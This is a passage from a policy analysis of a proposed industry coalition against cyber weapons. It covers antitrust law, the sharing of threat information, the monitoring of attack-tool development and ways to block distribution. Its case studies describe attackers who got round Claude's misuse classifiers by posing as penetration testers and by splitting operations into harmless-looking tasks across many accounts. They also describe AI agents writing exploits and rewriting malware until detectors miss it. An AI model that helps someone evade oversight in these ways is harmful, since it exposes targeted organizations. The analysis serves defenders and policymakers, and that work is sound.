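None of the seven restricts other people's software by joint decision. The principles on cyber mercenaries come closest, because they are directed at outsiders and commit the endorsers to detecting their activity. The 2023 announcement gives examples of earlier action by individual companies. Microsoft had disrupted one firm's hacking tools on its platform, Trend Micro had published research on a group of hackers for hire, and WhatsApp had sued the Israeli spyware maker NSO. But each chose its own target and acted under its own policies. The White House accord has stronger duties, but they apply only to the signatories' own models.

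A coalition that watched for dangerous software and jointly refused to carry it would therefore be something new.

### A broad group or a small one

The table suggests that it is hard for an agreement to have both many members and demanding duties. The letter with more than 100 signatures obliges nobody to do anything, while the accord with six signatories has specific tasks and dates. Seven cases can't prove a pattern, and the president's involvement may explain the accord's terms as well as its size does. Still, there is reason to expect one, because every company has to accept the duties before it signs. The least willing company therefore limits how demanding they can be, and a larger group is more likely to include a company whose business would suffer. Palantir, for example, sells to armies and intelligence agencies, while several endorsers of the 2023 principles are small IT consultancies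 that may have no suspicious customers to refuse.

Weak duties give a coalition much less control, even if it has more members. For example, a group of five hosting companies with 70 percent of the market might always refuse a listed tool, while a group of 40 with 95 percent of the market might refuse it one time in five. If a seller picks a host at random, weighted by market share, it will be refused 70 percent of the time with the small group and 19 percent of the time with the large one. However, the seller needs only one willing host, so it can get around either group.

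The members' market position matters more than their number. Apple and Google run the main app stores for iPhones and Android phones, so an agreement between them would do more to keep a program off phones than one among a hundred IT consultancies. Engelhardt and Maurer's model also depends on strong market power.

The strong market power that would make the coalition effective also makes an agreement risky under competition law. If a hundred minor companies refuse a product, its maker can go elsewhere, but a refusal by the only two app stores may put the maker out of business. A court will want to know whether the two stores had something to gain from that.

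A compromise would be a small core of companies with strict duties and a wider circle of companies that receive the core's warnings and decide for themselves what to do. The wider circle would add little control at first, but the core would learn from it about attacks it would otherwise miss.

### Agreements between competitors in US law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains somebody, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They have two ways of deciding what is unreasonable.

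Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, which means weighing the facts of each case. The plaintiff must show that the agreement harmed competition in some market. The defendants can respond that it also helped competition, for example by improving a product, but they are still likely to lose if the plaintiff shows that they could have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

Courts skip this inquiry for a few kinds of agreement because experience has shown that such agreements almost always do harm. Lawyers call these agreements illegal *per se*. Price fixing is the standard example, and defendants can't justify it by proving that the price was fair. Some group boycotts, in which competitors agree not to deal with someone, are also illegal *per se*.

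Whether a court applied the *per se* rule or the rule of reason would decide most cases against a coalition. Under the *per se* rule, the coalition would lose once the other side proved the agreement. Under the rule of reason, its lawyers could at least explain the restriction's purpose, though the trial might take years and depend on expert testimony. A private party that won under either rule would collect three times its losses.

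Section 1 of the Sherman Act doesn't apply to what a company decides alone. If Amazon's cloud business drops a hacking tool on its own judgment, it has made no agreement with a rival, but it has if it decides with Microsoft and Google that all three will drop the tool. A court can infer an agreement from what companies say and do, even if they sign nothing, although similar behavior isn't enough by itself.

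Public safety is a weaker defense than most people would expect. A professional society of engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument because it amounted to saying that competition itself was bad for the public. The Court left that judgment to Congress. A coalition would have a stronger defense if it could argue that its rule improved a product. For instance, cloud customers might well prefer a service that criminals can't use to attack them.

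### The dressmakers' guild

The closest precedent for companies privately policing their industry is the Fashion Originators' Guild of America, an association of dress designers, manufacturers and textile makers who objected to cheap copies of their designs. They had no patents or copyrights on the dresses, so the law gave them little help. The members therefore agreed not to sell to any shop that stocked copies.

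Guild members had the power to hurt retailers because in 1936 they sold more than 60 percent of American women's garments with a wholesale price of $10.75 or above. About 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate, more than half of them only because they feared losing their supplies.

The Guild enforced its scheme by sending shoppers into stores to look for copies. Its tribunals, including one for appeals, decided whether a dress was a copy. The Guild gave members lists of the retailers who had refused to cooperate, audited members' books, and fined those who sold to a listed retailer.

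The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Department of Justice, ordered the Guild to stop. In *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court upheld the order. The Court held that the FTC could refuse to hear the Guild's evidence that its methods were a reasonable response to copying. Justice Hugo Black compared this evidence to proof that a price-fixing ring had chosen reasonable prices.

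Two other parts of his opinion would worry a coalition's lawyers more. The Guild argued that copying was wrongful under state law. Black replied that even if it were wrongful in every state, private companies would have no right to violate federal law by combining against it. He also objected to the Guild's system of investigation, trial and punishment, calling the Guild an "extra-governmental agency" that had taken over a power belonging to Congress.

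A coalition on cyber weapons would need much the same apparatus as the Guild, including investigators to find listed tools, a panel to decide doubtful cases, a common list of sellers and some penalty for members who broke the agreement. A fair appeals process would benefit the people being judged, but it wouldn't remove the objection, because the Guild had one too.

### A joint refusal to host a tool

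The Supreme Court has become less strict about boycotts since 1941. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a purchasing cooperative had expelled an office-supply store without a hearing. The Court declined to treat the expulsion as automatically illegal because nobody had shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something a competitor needed. A year later, in a case about dentists who withheld X-rays from insurers, the Court said that the rule of automatic illegality was mainly for boycotts in which powerful companies press suppliers or customers not to deal with a competitor, but it still ruled against the dentists under the rule of reason. In 1998 the Court added that the automatic rule applies only if there is an agreement between direct competitors.

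Suppose a small security firm sells a penetration-testing kit online and never checks who is buying. The kit is on the coalition's list. Three cloud companies and two app stores agree not to host it, and the firm sues.

Its lawyers would first ask who competes with the firm. Microsoft and Google both sell security products and services. If their offerings overlap with the kit, the agreement resembles the Guild's, with large companies cutting off a smaller rival's access to customers. If the members sell nothing similar, they have less to gain from the firm's failure, and a court is more likely to weigh the case on its facts.

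The next issue would be whether the firm can manage without the coalition members' services. A kit that runs on a tester's own laptop can be sold from almost any website, so refusal by five large hosts might only inconvenience the firm. A firm selling a phone app has fewer alternatives. The members' market power would also matter more if they pressed others to join in, for example by refusing to serve payment companies that handled the firm's sales. The Guild put pressure on shops in this way, and a coalition would be wise to avoid anything similar.

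If the case reached the rule of reason, the coalition could argue that keeping unchecked attack tools off members' servers makes hosting safer and more attractive. The firm would answer that the members could have achieved this with less harm to competition by warning customers about the kit, sharing evidence of abuse, or letting each host decide alone.

If the refusal applied only to buyers, the members would keep selling the kit but turn away customers who couldn't show permission to attack their targets. Fewer people would have a reason to sue, and the firm would keep its honest customers. The seller-or-user approach has these advantages over a ban on products, in addition to treating testers better.

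Companies can break competition law even when they only write a standard together. In the 1980s American steel companies wanted to keep plastic pipe for electrical wiring out of a private fire-safety code that many states and cities had adopted as law. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic, which lost by four votes. A plastic-pipe maker sued the country's largest producer of steel pipe for wiring and won, and the Supreme Court let the victory stand in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988). A member could similarly use a capability test to get a rival's scanner onto the coalition's list of dangerous tools. Independent testers and a rule that competitors can't vote on each other's products would reduce that risk.

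### Sharing information about threats

Companies are much freer to warn each other about attacks. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with each other or with the federal government. Such signs include the address of an attacking server or a sample of malicious code.

The Act states that it does not permit boycotts, or exchanges of customer lists or plans for future competition. Two members could tell each other that a certain program had attacked their servers, but the Act would not protect an agreement to refuse to do business with the program's maker. It might not protect a shared list of customers who had failed an identity check either.

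The Act's future is also uncertain. *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (Roll Call, 2026) explains that the Act expired at the end of September 2025 and that Congress has since renewed it only for short periods in stopgap spending laws. The current extension runs until December 11, 2026. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has refused to allow a longer renewal unless it also stops officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035.

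The uncertainty seems to have done limited damage so far. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies exchange information about attacks. He told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though he thought new organizations might have held back. A new coalition would be one of those organizations. Daniel also wanted Congress to update the Act's definitions for AI. For instance, they could cover distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of another company's model.

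If the Act lapsed, sharing would not automatically become illegal. The Department of Justice and the FTC said in 2014, before the Act existed, that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But companies would lose the Act's guarantee, and cautious lawyers might tell them to share less.

### The European exemption test

A coalition of global companies would also have to satisfy European law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition by object or effect. The European Commission generally regards a collective boycott as restrictive by object, so it wouldn't have to prove that the boycott caused harm. It can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

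Unlike the Sherman Act, the article contains an exemption. Companies can rely on it if they prove that their agreement meets all four of these conditions:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- Every restriction in it is indispensable to that benefit.
- It does not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products in question.

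The best precedent for the coalition is a 1997 agreement by washing machine manufacturers and importers, who held more than 90 percent of the European market, to stop selling their least efficient models. The Commission accepted that this restricted competition, since buyers lost the cheapest machines, but it granted an exemption in 1999. It expected buyers to recover the extra cost through lower electricity bills, and it estimated that the benefit to society from reduced pollution was more than seven times the increase in purchase costs. The companies remained free to compete on price and quality.

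A joint refusal to host attack tools could meet the first condition if it made computers safer. The second is harder to meet because professional testers would lose a useful tool, while most of the benefit would go to millions of other computer users. By contrast, the buyers who paid for the washing machine agreement shared in its benefits because they also breathe the air. The coalition could reply that testers and their clients suffer from attacks too, but it would need evidence, and nobody has good figures on how many attacks such a refusal would prevent.

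The indispensability condition favors narrow rules. If checking buyers would stop most of the abuse, the members could hardly defend a ban on the product. The last condition depends on what else testers can buy. The coalition would be safest if several competing kits stayed on the market and any seller could get off the list by checking its customers.

The washing-machine companies were also giving up their own products, an advantage that legal drafting cannot give a coalition. An agreement to withhold members' own AI models from people they can't identify would resemble the washing-machine agreement more closely than an agreement to refuse an outsider's tool would. Agreements to withhold members' own models became the subject of an open dispute in the United States in 2026.

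### The dispute over AI safety agreements

The dispute began with a proposal to slow the development of the most capable AI models. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that certain safety conversations between companies would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law. Two days later OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company did not intend to wait for one. The following day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

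On September 18 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs rely on executives' own statements and press reports, not on leaked emails or secret meetings. They say that the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed their agreement in public, and they treat Amodei's remark about a waiver as proof that the companies knew they had a legal problem. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

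These are allegations, and a court may decide that the companies talked without agreeing to anything. But the case shows the legal risk of founding a coalition openly. A public charter with named members would be easy for the public to scrutinize, and would also give a plaintiff most of the evidence of an agreement. Keeping it secret would be worse, because judges and juries tend to infer from concealment that the parties had something to hide.

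A coalition can't count on a change in the law either. AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so they could coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration saw this as the companies' attempt to protect themselves from rivals, according to the title of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that sought both regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Outside the government, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse and suggested a structure for safety talks instead.

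Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* also reports that a senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about safety collaborations before judging them.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted specialists in November, and most of them also opposed an exemption. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes them without names. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited the engineers' case and objected to letting agencies or courts balance harm to competition against other social benefits at all. But several wanted the agencies to publish guidance, or to answer quickly when companies asked whether a particular plan was acceptable. One thought that a standard-setting organization could address safety concerns under existing law.

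The agencies currently offer little guidance on collaboration between competitors. They last issued general guidelines in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. They were still working on a replacement in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In the meantime, a company can describe its plan to the Department of Justice and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The letter reassures members, but it doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing.

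Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. The White House accord lends this some support, since it requires little agreement between rivals. Each signatory controls its own models and hires its own evaluators. But the president's approval alone would not protect a broader pact. In 1940, the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse price fixing by showing that federal officials had known about it and gone along with it.

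Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the president can arrange for companies to make voluntary agreements for national defense, which give participants a defense against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that there is no reasonable way to achieve an agreement's purpose with less harm to competition. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. It could probably do the same for cyber defense, but a government that uses cyber weapons itself would then supervise the coalition.

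### How much to decide together

Without such sponsorship, the founders would have to choose how much the members decide jointly. The table lists the options from safest to riskiest under US law.

| What members do together | Likely treatment under US law | Effect on dangerous software |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange technical signs of attacks | Protected while the 2015 Act is in force, and usually low risk without it | Earlier warning, but no restriction |
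| Pay independent testers to publish capability scores | Weighed on the facts; safer if competitors can't influence the tests | Each host can see which tools are powerful |
| Recommend checks on buyers, and let each member decide | Weighed on the facts, but a court may infer an agreement if everyone falls into line | Uneven restriction |
| Promise to refuse listed tools | Weighed on the facts at best; possibly automatic illegality if powerful members compete with the seller | Restriction by every member |
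| Refuse anyone else who deals with a listed seller | Closest to the Guild, and very hard to defend | Restriction beyond the membership |

The third option is probably the best starting point. Members would get the same scores and warnings, and the largest hosts might well reach similar conclusions. Each company should decide separately and record its reasons, such as customer complaints or attacks on its own servers. It should also be free to carry a tool that all the others have dropped.

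That freedom would weaken the coalition, because the most careful companies would lose customers to any member that keeps offering a tool they refuse. The founders could ask for a business review letter on a stricter version, in which members promise to check buyers but make no promise about particular products or sellers. This agreement would leave honest testers with a supplier and be easier to defend in Europe because it restricts less.

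## Monitoring how dangerous software is made and spread

Checking buyers helps only when somebody places an order. To find software that people write for themselves, steal or share, coalition members would have to look for signs of it on the services they run. On most of those services, they could learn a good deal about how software spreads but little about who is writing it.

### What each kind of company can see

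Signs of a single operation may be scattered across many companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking hacker with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless paid. The hacker downloaded 1.8 million Android apps from several app stores and searched them for access keys that developers had accidentally left in them. The hacker used ten machines rented from Amazon for this work and sent the keys that proved genuine to a group on the messaging service Telegram. A second program supplied stolen keys for accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

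Each of these companies could have noticed something odd, such as one customer downloading an unusually large number of apps, but a market researcher might do that too. Anthropic could describe the whole operation because the hacker used its AI model, Claude.

| Kind of company | Signs of development | Signs of spread or use | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code hosts | Successive versions of a project | Copies, downloads and links | Code that never leaves its author's machine; private projects, unless the host opens them |
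| Package registries, which supply programmers with ready-made components | Few, apart from trial uploads | New packages, their uploaders and the number of downloads | What a package does after installation |
| App stores | Test versions that developers submit | Installations, payments and complaints | Apps from other sources; code that an app fetches after review |
| Operating-system makers | Suspicious files on a developer's machine, if security reporting is on | The same file on many machines; blocked attacks | Machines with reporting off; rival systems |
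| Cloud providers | Rented machines, payments and volume of traffic | Traffic to victims, and victims' complaints | What customers run inside their machines, which providers don't normally inspect |
| Email and messaging services | Very few | Attachments, links, and who writes to whom | The contents of end-to-end encrypted messages |
| AI companies that host their models | Requests to write or test code, and the model's answers | Commands that the model runs against a victim | Work done with another company's model, an open-weight model or none |

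Someone who writes an exploit on a private machine and tests it on a copy of the target product can avoid nearly all of this monitoring, because millions of other people download the same product and programming tools. Companies sometimes find such software by luck. The Russian security company Kaspersky says its antivirus product found American intelligence hacking tools on a home computer in 2014 and uploaded an archive that included their source code. But a careful developer turns off that kind of reporting.

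A code host that monitored only public projects would miss most of the work on its platform, and would usually find an exploit only when its author published it. According to It's FOSS's *GitHub’s 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends*, 63 percent of the projects on GitHub are public, but 81.5 percent of contributions in 2025 went to private ones.

A company that hosts an AI model can see attack-tool development that no code host or app store would see. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Sixty-nine percent had used Claude to develop attack tools, while only 6.5 percent had used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. The sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail,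 so it can't show how attackers in general work.

### Two groups that Anthropic detected

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group was using Claude to break into organizations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The human operators mainly chose targets, reviewed results and approved the most important steps.

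Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, described the detection to Congress that December, in testimony included in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Anthropic monitors Claude with classifiers, which are models trained to recognize suspicious requests, and with rules that flag patterns typical of malicious software. One of these systems raised an alarm within two weeks of the first attack Anthropic could confirm. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts, warned the targets and contacted the authorities. The public learned of the campaign in November.

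The operators had told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defenses. They also divided the attack into small tasks, spread them over many accounts and hid where their traffic came from. Each task looked harmless alone, and most of the tools were free programs that honest testers use routinely. A search for listed or unusual software would probably have found nothing worth reporting. Only the sustained activity, which peaked at several operations per second, revealed the group.

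Outsiders could check very little of this. Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as the address of an attacking server, that other organizations can use to check whether the same attacker has been in their systems. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the report contained nothing defenders could act on. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, replied that the company had shared the indicators privately, and said he couldn't disclose all the evidence that pointed to China. The evidence he did disclose included usage logs in which the operators worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. These patterns suggest a link to China, but outsiders still had to take Anthropic's word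 for who was responsible and how many victims there were.

A 2026 case is more relevant to weapons development. Anthropic found that a Chinese-speaking group, probably based in Changsha and including two undergraduates, had set up AI agents to look for flaws in security products and network equipment around the clock. The agents studied copies of the products, identified possible flaws, wrote exploits and tested them in a private lab. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

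Ten years earlier, research like this would have left almost no trace outside the lab. This research did leave traces, but Anthropic did not stop it in time. The group already had working exploits for several families of equipment and had tried to use exploits against government organizations' equipment. Banning its accounts ended its access to the agents, but the group still had the exploits.

Both groups were visible because they chose a model whose maker monitored its use. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group could have built something in-house instead, and suspected that the 2025 operators had wanted to be noticed. Other attackers hide among legitimate customers, such as a hacker who targeted European political parties in 2026 and used stolen access keys for a month, so that the requests appeared to come from the keys' owners.

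### An illustration of false alarms

At the December hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner suggested that a request for help finding one's own vulnerabilities should raise "an instant flag". Such a rule might have exposed the espionage group on its first day, but it would also have flagged every company trying to secure its own computers.

Even a much better detector would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a code host receives 10 million new projects, of which 100 are dangerous. Its detector catches 95 percent of the dangerous projects and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. It would then flag 95 dangerous projects and about 10,000 harmless ones.

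| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New projects | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |
| Flagged | 95 | about 10,000 | about 10,095 |
| Not flagged | 5 | about 9,989,900 | about 9,989,905 |

The detector wrongly flags only one harmless project in a thousand, but there are about 100,000 harmless projects for every dangerous one, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the projects it flags are dangerous. For half of its flags to be right, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless project in 105,000.

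People would have to review the results. If each review took two hours, 10,095 reviews would take about 20,000 hours, or eleven people working full time for a year. At $100 an hour, that is about $2 million, or $21,000 for each dangerous project found. The real volume is higher, since developers created more than 121 million projects on GitHub in 2025, according to It's FOSS. At the same error rate, that many projects would produce about 121,000 false alarms and require more than 130 reviewers. A company like Microsoft, which owns GitHub, could afford them.

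Making the reviews accurate would be harder. GitHub bans content that supports "unlawful active attack or malware campaigns" but makes an allowance for dual-use software, so a reviewer who recognizes an exploit still has to judge what it is for. If reviewers got 95 percent of these judgments right, they would condemn about 90 dangerous projects and 500 harmless ones, so about five out of six condemned projects would be harmless. Many of the harmless ones would belong to security researchers, because their work looks most like an attacker's, and the same researchers might be flagged repeatedly.

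Counting how many attack techniques someone uses would not help much either. The 2025 espionage group received the highest possible risk score from Guru and colleagues, but several low-risk users in their study used more techniques than the group's 30. The group stood out because it had linked its techniques into an operation that ran largely by itself. A company can notice this only by following an account, or several connected accounts, over time.

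The results are much better when a company starts with a lead, such as a victim's complaint or the address of an attacking server. If a lead narrows the search to 1,000 accounts, 100 of them dangerous, the same detector flags 95 dangerous accounts and about one harmless one. Many leads would come from other companies.

### Pooling what members find

The simplest thing for members to exchange is a file's hash, a short string of characters computed from its contents. Identical files have the same hash, so a company can search its servers for a malicious file with almost no false alarms, and without receiving a copy or looking at anyone's other files.

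But even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash. A Russian espionage group described by Anthropic had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, rewrite it until they no longer could. Against such a group, a shared hash might be useless soon after members received it. A description of how the malware behaves would stay useful for longer, but it would also match more legitimate programs.

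Companies can also combine what each knows about the same attacker. Members of the Russian group had taken control of hotel Wi-Fi systems to deliver malware to guests. Anthropic could see them using Claude to build and run their tools, and Microsoft published its own account of the hotel attacks in July 2026. Because the two companies had different evidence, outsiders had more reason to believe them than in the 2025 case. Anthropic's report also included some indicators of compromise.

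Pooling threat information will matter more if attackers divide their work between AI models. The hacker who attacked European parties already used different models to check findings. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools, but someone who gave half of a job to Gemini and half to Claude might look harmless to both Google and Anthropic. Anthropic has agreements to share threat information with other AI developers, and American law protects most exchanges of technical signs of threats for now. But to match two halves of an operation, the companies might have to compare customers' requests, which they have much stronger reasons to keep private.

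### How shared warnings can leak

Details of software flaws that haven't been fixed yet are among the most useful information to share and the most dangerous to leak. Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program, Microsoft gives these details to security firms before it releases a fix, so that their products can block attacks from the day the fix comes out. Microsoft releases most of its fixes on one Tuesday each month, and attackers can then compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw and attack customers who haven't installed the fix.

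Members of Microsoft's program sign a confidentiality agreement and may not make or sell attack tools, including penetration-testing tools. They must also report back on the protections they build. Experienced members that share threat data receive details five days before Microsoft releases the repairs, and members with a shorter record receive them 24 hours before. A small, invitation-only group helps Microsoft test its guidance.

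In the summer of 2025, Microsoft investigated whether someone had leaked its warning about a flaw in SharePoint, its program for sharing documents. FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), from a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on China, reports that Microsoft told members about the flaw three times between June 24 and July 7. Attackers began exploiting it on July 7 and broke into at least half a dozen US government agencies, among other victims. Microsoft concluded that the attackers were Chinese.

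About a dozen Chinese companies belonged to MAPP, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here*. In July, Microsoft limited access for companies in countries that require them to report vulnerabilities to the government, and it confirmed the change on August 20, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). Those members would no longer get demonstration code, only a general written description at the same time as the patch. Microsoft's current terms let them have general information six hours before the patch.

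To FDD, the restriction appears to confirm that Beijing passes MAPP information to its hackers. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove a leak. A researcher had demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a hacking contest in Berlin that May, so people outside the program knew a flaw existed, and the attackers may have found it themselves. SC Media UK's *Microsoft Restricts Chinese Firms' Early Vulnerability Warning System Access* notes that Microsoft released no details of its investigation and didn't name the restricted companies. Microsoft had earlier grounds for concern. In 2012 it suspended a Chinese member for breaking the confidentiality agreement, and it reportedly suspected another leak before attacks on tens of thousands of organizations in 2021.

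Better vetting might not have kept the Chinese companies out. Mei Danowski, who studies China's security industry, considered two of them, VenusTech and NSFOCUS, reasonable choices for Microsoft if they weren't on a sanctions list (The Wire China, *Microsoft's Hacking Headache*, 2025). She said both were long-established firms with large global businesses. But experts told The Wire China that Chinese security companies are more willing than others to take part in offensive hacking.

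The risk of a leak grows with membership. If each member has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking in a given year, the chance that at least one of n members leaks is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10 percent for ten members and 63 percent for a hundred. A coalition could therefore give details of unrepaired flaws only to its core members and send the others hashes and server addresses, which do less damage if they leak. It could also vary the wording of each member's copy so that it could trace a leaked document to its source. Excluding members by country is cruder, because it leaves the customers of honest companies in those countries with less protection.

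### Privacy

Anthropic worked out details about the Changsha students, including what they studied, where one had interned and which company was interviewing that student for a job. Few people will feel sorry for them, since their group had stolen students' personal data from an education company. But Anthropic's systems also have to examine honest customers' requests, because nobody knows in advance which accounts are malicious.

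Code can be just as sensitive. A private project may contain a start-up's main product or a researcher's unreported zero-day. GitHub's terms of service, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, describe the contents of private projects as "confidential to you". If coalition reviewers could open private projects, employees of one technology company might read a competitor's unreleased code. A central collection of suspicious projects would also be a valuable target for thieves.

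In the illustration, people would open about 10,000 harmless projects to find 95 dangerous ones, which weakens the defense of monitoring that software does the scanning and people look only at what it flags. The defense that users accept a service's terms and are free to leave is also weak if the coalition includes most of the large services, as it must to have much power.

A better reply is that attackers invade privacy too. The hacker who targeted European parties built a search engine from stolen records, including national health identifiers, and published it so anyone could look up people connected with a political movement. Monitoring that stops such a person early may protect far more privacy than it invades, although this doesn't justify reading everyone's files to find attackers.

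Searching only for known files would be much less intrusive, but people would have to trust whoever wrote the list. In 2021 Apple announced a plan to check photos being uploaded from iPhones to iCloud against a database of known child abuse images. Critics warned that governments could make the company search for other material, and Apple abandoned the plan in 2022. A coalition's list would raise the same concern, since nobody can tell from a file's hash whether the file is malware or a banned pamphlet. Independent auditors would need to examine the files themselves.

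Existing law sets some limits on how companies can process and share data for this monitoring. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 requires companies to remove personal information that they know is unrelated to a threat before they share data under the act. European data protection law recognizes network security as a legitimate reason to process personal data, but only as far as strictly necessary.

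A coalition could reasonably scan public projects for anything suspicious and check private ones only against an audited list of known malicious files. Reviewers would open a private project only if outside evidence pointed to it and a second person approved. Each member would publish how many private projects it had opened and how many proved harmless. Messaging services would keep their encryption, because weakening it would make everyone easier to attack, and would rely on users to report malicious files. AI companies would still have to scan requests automatically, since their models may carry out an attack themselves, but they could apply the same limits to human review. Under these rules, a code host would usually miss a new weapon in a private project until someone used it.

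## Blocking distribution and use

Members would usually discover weapons late, so they would mostly block software that people had already published or used. They could delete it from the site distributing it, keep it out of app stores, cancel its digital signature, set operating systems to block it, shut down the servers controlling it, or fix the flaw it exploits.

Attackers can switch off any protection on their own computers, so technical controls work mainly on the services attackers get from others and on victims' machines.

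### Six places to block software

A code host can delete a project or close an account within minutes. In June 2026 Microsoft disabled more than 70 GitHub projects that hackers had infected with malware (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them*). Deletion stops new downloads from that site but doesn't affect existing copies. A popular project may have thousands of copies, because programmers usually work on a complete copy on their own machines. Anyone who has a copy can upload it to another host.

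GitHub also runs npm, a large registry of JavaScript components. GitHub allows exploits on its code host for research, but it regards npm as a place for installing and running code. A stricter rule makes sense on npm because programmers often install a component without reading it.

Apple and Google check apps before admitting them to their stores, which usually takes a few hours to a few days. They can remove an app later, and Google can also disable a harmful app on phones that already have it. Most iPhone users can't easily install apps from anywhere else. Even in the European Union, where the law makes Apple allow rival stores, Apple checks each app for malware first. Android is more open to apps from other sources. Store review can't stop tools that attackers run on laptops, or spyware that enters a phone through an exploit instead of a store.

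Code signing works outside the stores too. A developer signs a program with a secret key, and a certificate links the key to the developer's name. The operating system can then check who signed the program and whether anyone has changed it since. If the issuer revokes the certificate, machines that check for revocation will reject the programs signed with it. In 2019 researchers found that Exodus, spyware made by an Italian company, was reaching iPhones. It was signed with a certificate that Apple gives businesses for their employees' apps, and Apple revoked the certificate.

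Revocation can also break harmless programs. Earlier in 2019 Apple revoked a certificate of the same type because Facebook had used it to distribute a data-collecting app to the public, and Facebook's internal apps stopped working. Signing offers little protection against an attacker who has stolen an honest company's key. Stuxnet, for example, carried valid signatures from two Taiwanese hardware makers. Windows also runs many unsigned programs if the user clicks past a warning.

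Operating-system makers keep lists of files and signers that their security software should block. They can send a new entry to most machines within hours, but a broad entry also affects honest users. In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Disrupting Cracked Cobalt Strike* (2024), a Microsoft investigator explained that the company's antivirus product, Defender, treats every version of Cobalt Strike as malware, including licensed ones. A tester who has the system owner's permission may therefore have to arrange an exception.

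Operating system makers are slower to block drivers, the programs that connect the system to hardware, because a mistake could stop a customer's computer from working. Some ransomware gangs install a genuine but flawed driver and use it to disable security products. Bridewell's *2026 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) found that this technique was still in use in 2025. Microsoft has a blocklist for such drivers, but many Windows 10 machines received no new entries for almost three years, until Microsoft fixed a fault in late 2022.

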